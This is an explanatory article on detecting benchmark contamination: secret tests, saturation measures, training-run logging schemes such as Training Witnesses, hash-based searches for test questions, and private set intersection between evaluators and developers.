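Scores can also leak information if the developer receives them and can repeat the test. Ishida and colleagues' automated search used only total scores to push a model above CapBencher's cap. The pilot's design lets the evaluator prevent this by approving only one run per model and withholding the results until the developer has released the model.

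### Whether secret tests stay useful for longer

Even with an enclave, a developer can prepare for a secret test without seeing its questions. Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of interactive puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic had developed the model after the puzzles' format became public. Anthropic could have trained it on similar puzzles, though it has not explained the gain and nothing shows that it trained on the actual tasks. But on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 was statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

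A 2026 ICML paper appears to cast further doubt on the value of keeping tests secret. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test can no longer reliably separate the best models. They found high or very high saturation in 29, and no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks.

They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first- and fifth-placed models with the uncertainty in their scores. If the two models score *s*₁ and *s*₅ on a test of *n* questions, the uncertainty and the saturation index are

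SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*]

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. If the leading model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 questions, the uncertainty is 4.0 percentage points and the index is 0.78, which counts as high.

The usual formula divides by *n* instead of √*n*. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the analysis. With the usual formula, the same test would have an uncertainty of 0.4 points and an index of practically zero. When the researchers switched to that formula, the benchmarks' order stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation categories. The finding that nearly half of benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula. Their formula also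 favours larger tests by design, so the finding that larger tests saturate less is rather unsurprising.

The comparison between public and private tests is weaker still, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If 29 of the 60 are saturated and secrecy makes no difference, four chosen at random have about a 6% chance of all being unsaturated. So even if none of the private tests had been saturated, a simple count would have fallen just short of the usual 5% standard for evidence that secrecy helps. Akhtar and colleagues are right to warn against relying on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful, but they can't conclude from their data that secrecy has no effect.

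Saturation also differs from contamination. Five models may all score about 95% on a secret test because they have learned to do the task. The scores are still valid, but the test no longer separates the models.

Contamination can make a benchmark look less saturated. In the example above, suppose leaked answers raised only the leading model's score, from 92% to 99%. The index would fall from 0.78 to 0.0003, and the benchmark would appear to separate the top models very well. If the leak instead raised all five models to 99%, the index would rise to 1. An evaluator therefore can't determine from the index alone whether models have seen the questions.

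Comparing results on AILuminate's practice and private prompts could be a more direct test, like comparing GSM8K with GSM1k, if the two sets are equally difficult. Running both sets in an enclave would keep the private prompts secret, so they could be reused in the next comparison.

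## Training Witnesses: proving what a model was trained on

Even if an enclave keeps a test secret while a model takes it, and a hash of the weights identifies the model, the developer may have trained that model on the same questions months earlier. Ruling this out requires evidence about the training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) examined the leading models of 30 developers and found that only nine had released their training data or published adequate figures on its overlap with the tests whose results they reported.

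*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that to find test questions in training data, outsiders must at least be able to ask whether a given text is in it, and no current policy requires developers to answer such questions. California's AB 2013, for example, requires only a high-level summary of the data. Even if a developer did answer, outsiders would need a way to check the answer.

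### Retracing a training run

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed that developers give an auditor a transcript of the training run, containing the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals). The auditor retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and checks whether the result is close to the recorded weights. An exact match is unlikely because the hardware introduces small random differences.

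A dishonest developer might look for a second, innocent dataset that seems to lead to the same final weights. To prevent this, the developer has to derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a seed that depends on the data:

*s* = H(H(*d*₁) ‖ H(*d*₂) ‖ … ‖ H(*d*ₙ) ‖ *r*)

Here H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the items of data and *r* is a number the developer picks. Changing one character of one item changes the seed, the starting weights and the order of all the data. The real checkpoints would then no longer match the altered data.

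Retraining every segment would take as much compute as the original run, so the auditor retrains only a few. For the others, Choi and colleagues use a test that needs less compute. A model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should be better at predicting the data in the segment before it. Applying the test to 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much compute as training.

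This approach is weak against contamination, because the auditor can't run the low-compute test on text that the developer left out of the transcript. Retraining a segment can expose additions if they are large enough. In an experiment with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it exposed a segment to which the researchers had added 5% undeclared code, or about 25 million tokens. An evaluation set of 500 questions at 200 tokens each has only 100,000 tokens. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist in advance, and it requires the developer to show the auditor confidential data.

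### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record the run as it happens. The trainer runs the training and may be dishonest. A second program, the prover, runs beside it and keeps a log, which a verifier elsewhere checks. The prover includes a small obfuscated component, the attestor, which holds secret keys. For each update to the weights, the system works as follows:

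1. The prover logs short fingerprints of the current weights and of the optimizer's state (the running averages that help determine the next update). It also logs hashes of the batch of text that the trainer says it will use.
2. The trainer performs the update, and the prover logs fingerprints of the new weights and state.
3. The prover hashes these entries with the previous record and a number unique to the run, and turns the result into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 0.01 or less, the prover has to check the update.
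4. To check an update, the prover runs the declared training program again on the declared batch, from the same starting point, and compares the results.
5. The attestor signs the record, which includes a hash of the one before, and replaces its signing key.

The draw comes after the prover has logged the result, so the trainer can't wait to see whether it will be checked before deciding to cheat. But if the trainer could compute the draw itself, it could grind, changing a dishonest update slightly until the draw didn't select it. The attestor prevents this by stamping each hash with a secret value that it changes after every use, so the trainer gets only one draw per update. Replacing the signing key also stops a thief who steals the current key from rewriting earlier records.

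Comparing billions of weights in full at every update would be slow, so the prover multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, then hashes the result to get a fingerprint. If this multiplication reduces a row of 1,000 weights to 10 numbers, any change that leaves all 10 numbers the same must alter at least 11 of the weights. Anyone with the released model's weights can compute this fingerprint and look for it in the log, and a match ties the model to the run. The published system therefore doesn't cover models that outsiders can only query.

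Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When they trained the largest across two graphics cards and checked 1% of updates, the system added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. It detected nearly all the runs in which they had added, removed or swapped enough text to matter by the standards of data-poisoning research. Choi and colleagues' tests did not reliably detect the additions. Liu and Sharma also tried to change a finished model's responses to chosen texts without changing its fingerprint, but could not do so to any meaningful extent.

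### Hiding a test in a few updates

In these experiments, the undeclared text was scattered evenly through the run and so affected many updates. A developer who wanted to slip in a test could concentrate it in a few. With a 1% chance of a check on each update, the chance of catching at least one of *k* dishonest updates is at most 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

| Dishonest updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
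| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 training run, each update used 491,520 tokens, enough for nearly five copies of the 500-question test. In Schaeffer and colleagues' MATH experiments, scores jumped at roughly a hundred copies. Training on that many would take about 20 updates and go undetected 82% of the time. To detect it 95% of the time, the prover would have to check about 14% of all updates.

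Liu and Sharma argue that repeating the run until the cheating goes undetected is impractical, because it would take about 100 full runs on average. That figure is right for about 460 dishonest updates, but with 20 it would take only 1.2 runs on average. A better protection is their rule that the verifier registers one attempt for each run number and counts an abandoned run as a failure.

The system also depends on the attestor, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. A trainer who extracted the attestor's keys could sign a false log. Liu and Sharma assume this can't happen. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a log, and it failed, but they don't present this as a full security audit. They also describe a slower version that replaces the obfuscated component with cryptographic proofs.

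The log doesn't show where the starting weights came from, either. A developer could start with a model already trained on the test, then log a full training run that doesn't include it. Deriving the starting weights from a public random number would prevent this for a new model, but checking a model built on an older one would require the older run's log too. The training program could also contain the test, so the system measures the program's size. The size limit would have to be tight, because a 500-question test takes up less than a megabyte.

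### What other proofs of training establish

A zero-knowledge proof of every update would remove the need to trust the attestor, but it is slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters.

Proofs that require less computation also establish less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a finished model reaches a claimed value on inputs an auditor has chosen. The computation they require doesn't depend on how long training lasted, but they don't establish what data the developer used. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the auditor learns only the claimed value and nothing about the training data.

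*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) proposes a way to prove whether a model probably trained on a given text. The developer computes the log probability that the model assigns to each token, averages the lowest few, and proves whether the average exceeds a threshold. The proof guarantees that the calculation is correct, but concluding from it that the model trained on the text is still a statistical guess. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues warn that developers can defeat such tests by fine-tuning a model not to reveal its training data.

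### Searching the log for a test question

To make the log searchable, the prover slides a window of *L* tokens along each batch and hashes the text at every position. Liu and Sharma's code example uses 32 tokens. Each token has a number, and the hash of a window is

*h* = *t*₁*a*ᴸ⁻¹ + *t*₂*a*ᴸ⁻² + … + *t*ʟ (mod *p*)

where *a* is a fixed number, *p* is a large prime and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. This is called a rolling hash because each value can be computed quickly from the one before.

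For example, let *L* = 3, *a* = 10 and *p* = 97. The tokens 4, 7, 2 give 472, which leaves a remainder of 84 when divided by 97. If the next token is 9, the prover removes the 4, shifts the rest one place left and adds the 9: (84 − 4 × 100) × 10 + 9 = −3,151, which leaves a remainder of 50. Hashing 7, 2, 9 from scratch also gives 50, the remainder of 729.

A verifier hashes the windows of a test question in the same way and looks for the hashes in the log. For example, the invented question "A farmer has 17 sheep and buys 5 more each week. How many sheep does the farmer have after 6 weeks?" has 21 words and therefore 14 windows of eight words. If the training data contains an exact copy, all 14 will match.

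Changing "week" to "month" means the eight windows containing that word no longer match, but the other six still do. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), a paper on a tool for searching web-scale text, classifies a test item as clean if less than 20% of its 50-character stretches appear in the data, and dirty if at least 80% do. Six matches out of 14, or about 43%, would fall between those thresholds and make the question suspicious.

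Replacing "buys" with "gets" and the second "sheep" with "animals" hides the question completely, because no run of eight matching words remains. The paraphrase "Starting with 17 sheep, a farmer adds 5 every week. How big is the flock after 6 weeks?" shares at most three words in a row with the original, and a German translation would share only the numbers. A model could still learn the answer, 47, from any of these versions.

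With a 32-token window, the system could miss even an exact copy of this question, which is only about 25 tokens long. Shorter windows find more copies but also cause more false alarms. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues cite a law school admission test question that matched training text on the stock phrase "could be a complete and accurate list".

### Contamination in other words

Shen and colleagues consider this "dependence on exactness" a key drawback of cryptographic methods. They suggest these methods may mainly suit information with only one possible form, such as metadata and timestamps.

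Reworded test questions turn up in training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports finding Chinese versions of problems from the MATH-500 benchmark, some altered to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer. These versions shared almost no word sequences with the test. The developers used a language model to judge possible matches and removed these problems before training.

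In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for items that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in the programming benchmark CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Standard filters, applied together, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. Calling the MBPP duplicates contamination stretches the term, though, because one of the tasks is to flatten a nested list, an exercise that almost any large collection of code will contain.

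Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. When reworded questions made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the researchers had estimated for Olmo's data, scores on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The experiment doesn't show that such text inflated Olmo's MuSR score, because the researchers wrote the reworded questions themselves and their search found nothing like MuSR in Olmo's data.

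A developer can rule out paraphrases by fixing its training data before anyone writes the test. Shen and colleagues suggest research on methods for a developer to commit to its dataset before training and then prove that every update used only that data. Suppose the developer timestamps a Merkle root of its data on 1 March and an evaluator writes new questions in April. The proof would then rule out copies, paraphrases and translations of the questions, because they did not exist when the developer fixed the data. The evaluator would have to avoid adapting older problems.

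This is the reverse of committing to a test before training, and it fits poorly with post-training, when developers keep adding data. Any data added after the evaluator wrote the questions would need its own search.

### Comparing a secret test with secret training data

An evaluator can search a Training Witnesses log without revealing its test by downloading the log and hashing the questions on its own computer. But if the log lists the window hashes in order, as Liu and Sharma's definition implies, a reader can reconstruct the developer's training text. In the example with tokens 4, 7, 2 and 9, subtracting ten times the first hash from the second cancels the tokens that both windows share, leaving a value that depends only on the 4 that left and the 9 that entered. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens and a 61-bit prime, usually only one pair of tokens will fit, and a computer can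 find it almost instantly.

Liu and Sharma's public website stores the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact table that shows whether a hash is definitely absent or probably present, but not where it occurred. Someone who knows 31 consecutive tokens of the training data can still extend the text one token at a time by testing every possible next token against the filter.

Private set intersection can protect both sides. As *Federated Analytics* (2023) defines it, the parties learn which items their sets have in common and nothing else. A common version works like this:

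1. The evaluator turns each window of the test into a number *x*, picks a secret number *e* and sends *x*ᵉ.
2. The developer picks a secret number *d* and sends back (*x*ᵉ)ᵈ. It also sends *y*ᵈ for each window *y* of its training data.
3. The evaluator computes (*y*ᵈ)ᵉ and looks for matches. If *x* and *y* are the same, so are the two results.

Both sides keep only remainders after dividing by a large prime, so neither can work back to the other's text. With a prime of 23, *e* = 3 and *d* = 5, a window numbered 4 becomes 18 and then 3 if the evaluator goes first, or 12 and then 3 if the developer does. A different window, numbered 9, becomes 6 in the end, which doesn't match.

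The developer learns only how many windows the test has. If it shuffles its replies, the evaluator learns how many windows match but not which ones. The main drawback is the amount of data the developer would have to send. At 32 bytes per window, that would be about 280 gigabytes for the GPT-2 run and 320 terabytes for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

The basic method doesn't check what each side enters. A developer could leave out the contaminated files, and an evaluator could enter newspaper articles instead of test questions to find out which ones the developer had used. Du, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *DP-PSI*, warn that even when both sides are honest, the result can single out an individual item, so their version gives an approximate result, which would still be enough to distinguish 3 copied questions from 300.

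To prevent false inputs, both sides would have to prove that their data matched earlier commitments, such as a Merkle root for the test set and a training log for the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could provide the developer's proof. The developer commits to its dataset and weights, proves that training on the dataset produced the weights, and can later prove the result of any calculation on the dataset that an auditor requests.

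A secure enclave could instead check both commitments and compare the files directly. It could also run a language model to look for paraphrases, which hash matching can't find, though the model would miss some. The model that Spiesberger and colleagues used missed 30% of one type of CodeForces duplicate that they had identified by hand.

### Training that leaves no match

A complete log still covers only one training run. A developer could train a separate model on the test, have it write thousands of practice problems, and train the official model on those. Every update in the official log would be accurate, and no window would match. To find the leak, the verifier would need to know where the practice problems came from and what the model that wrote them had trained on. The same leak could happen by accident if a developer buys synthetic data from a supplier. CapBencher's score cap might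 still flag it, but only if the practice problems passed on its published random answers.

Even without a leak, a developer can also prepare a model for a test by writing training tasks in the same format. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on half of MuSR improved scores on the other half but not on TrueDetective, a related set of detective puzzles. This suggests the models had learned something specific to MuSR, though the comparison is weak because Olmo did little better than guessing on TrueDetective. Some people would call such training legitimate practice. An evaluator can't settle whether it is from a log of the training data, but can test the same ability in a format the developer hasn't seen.
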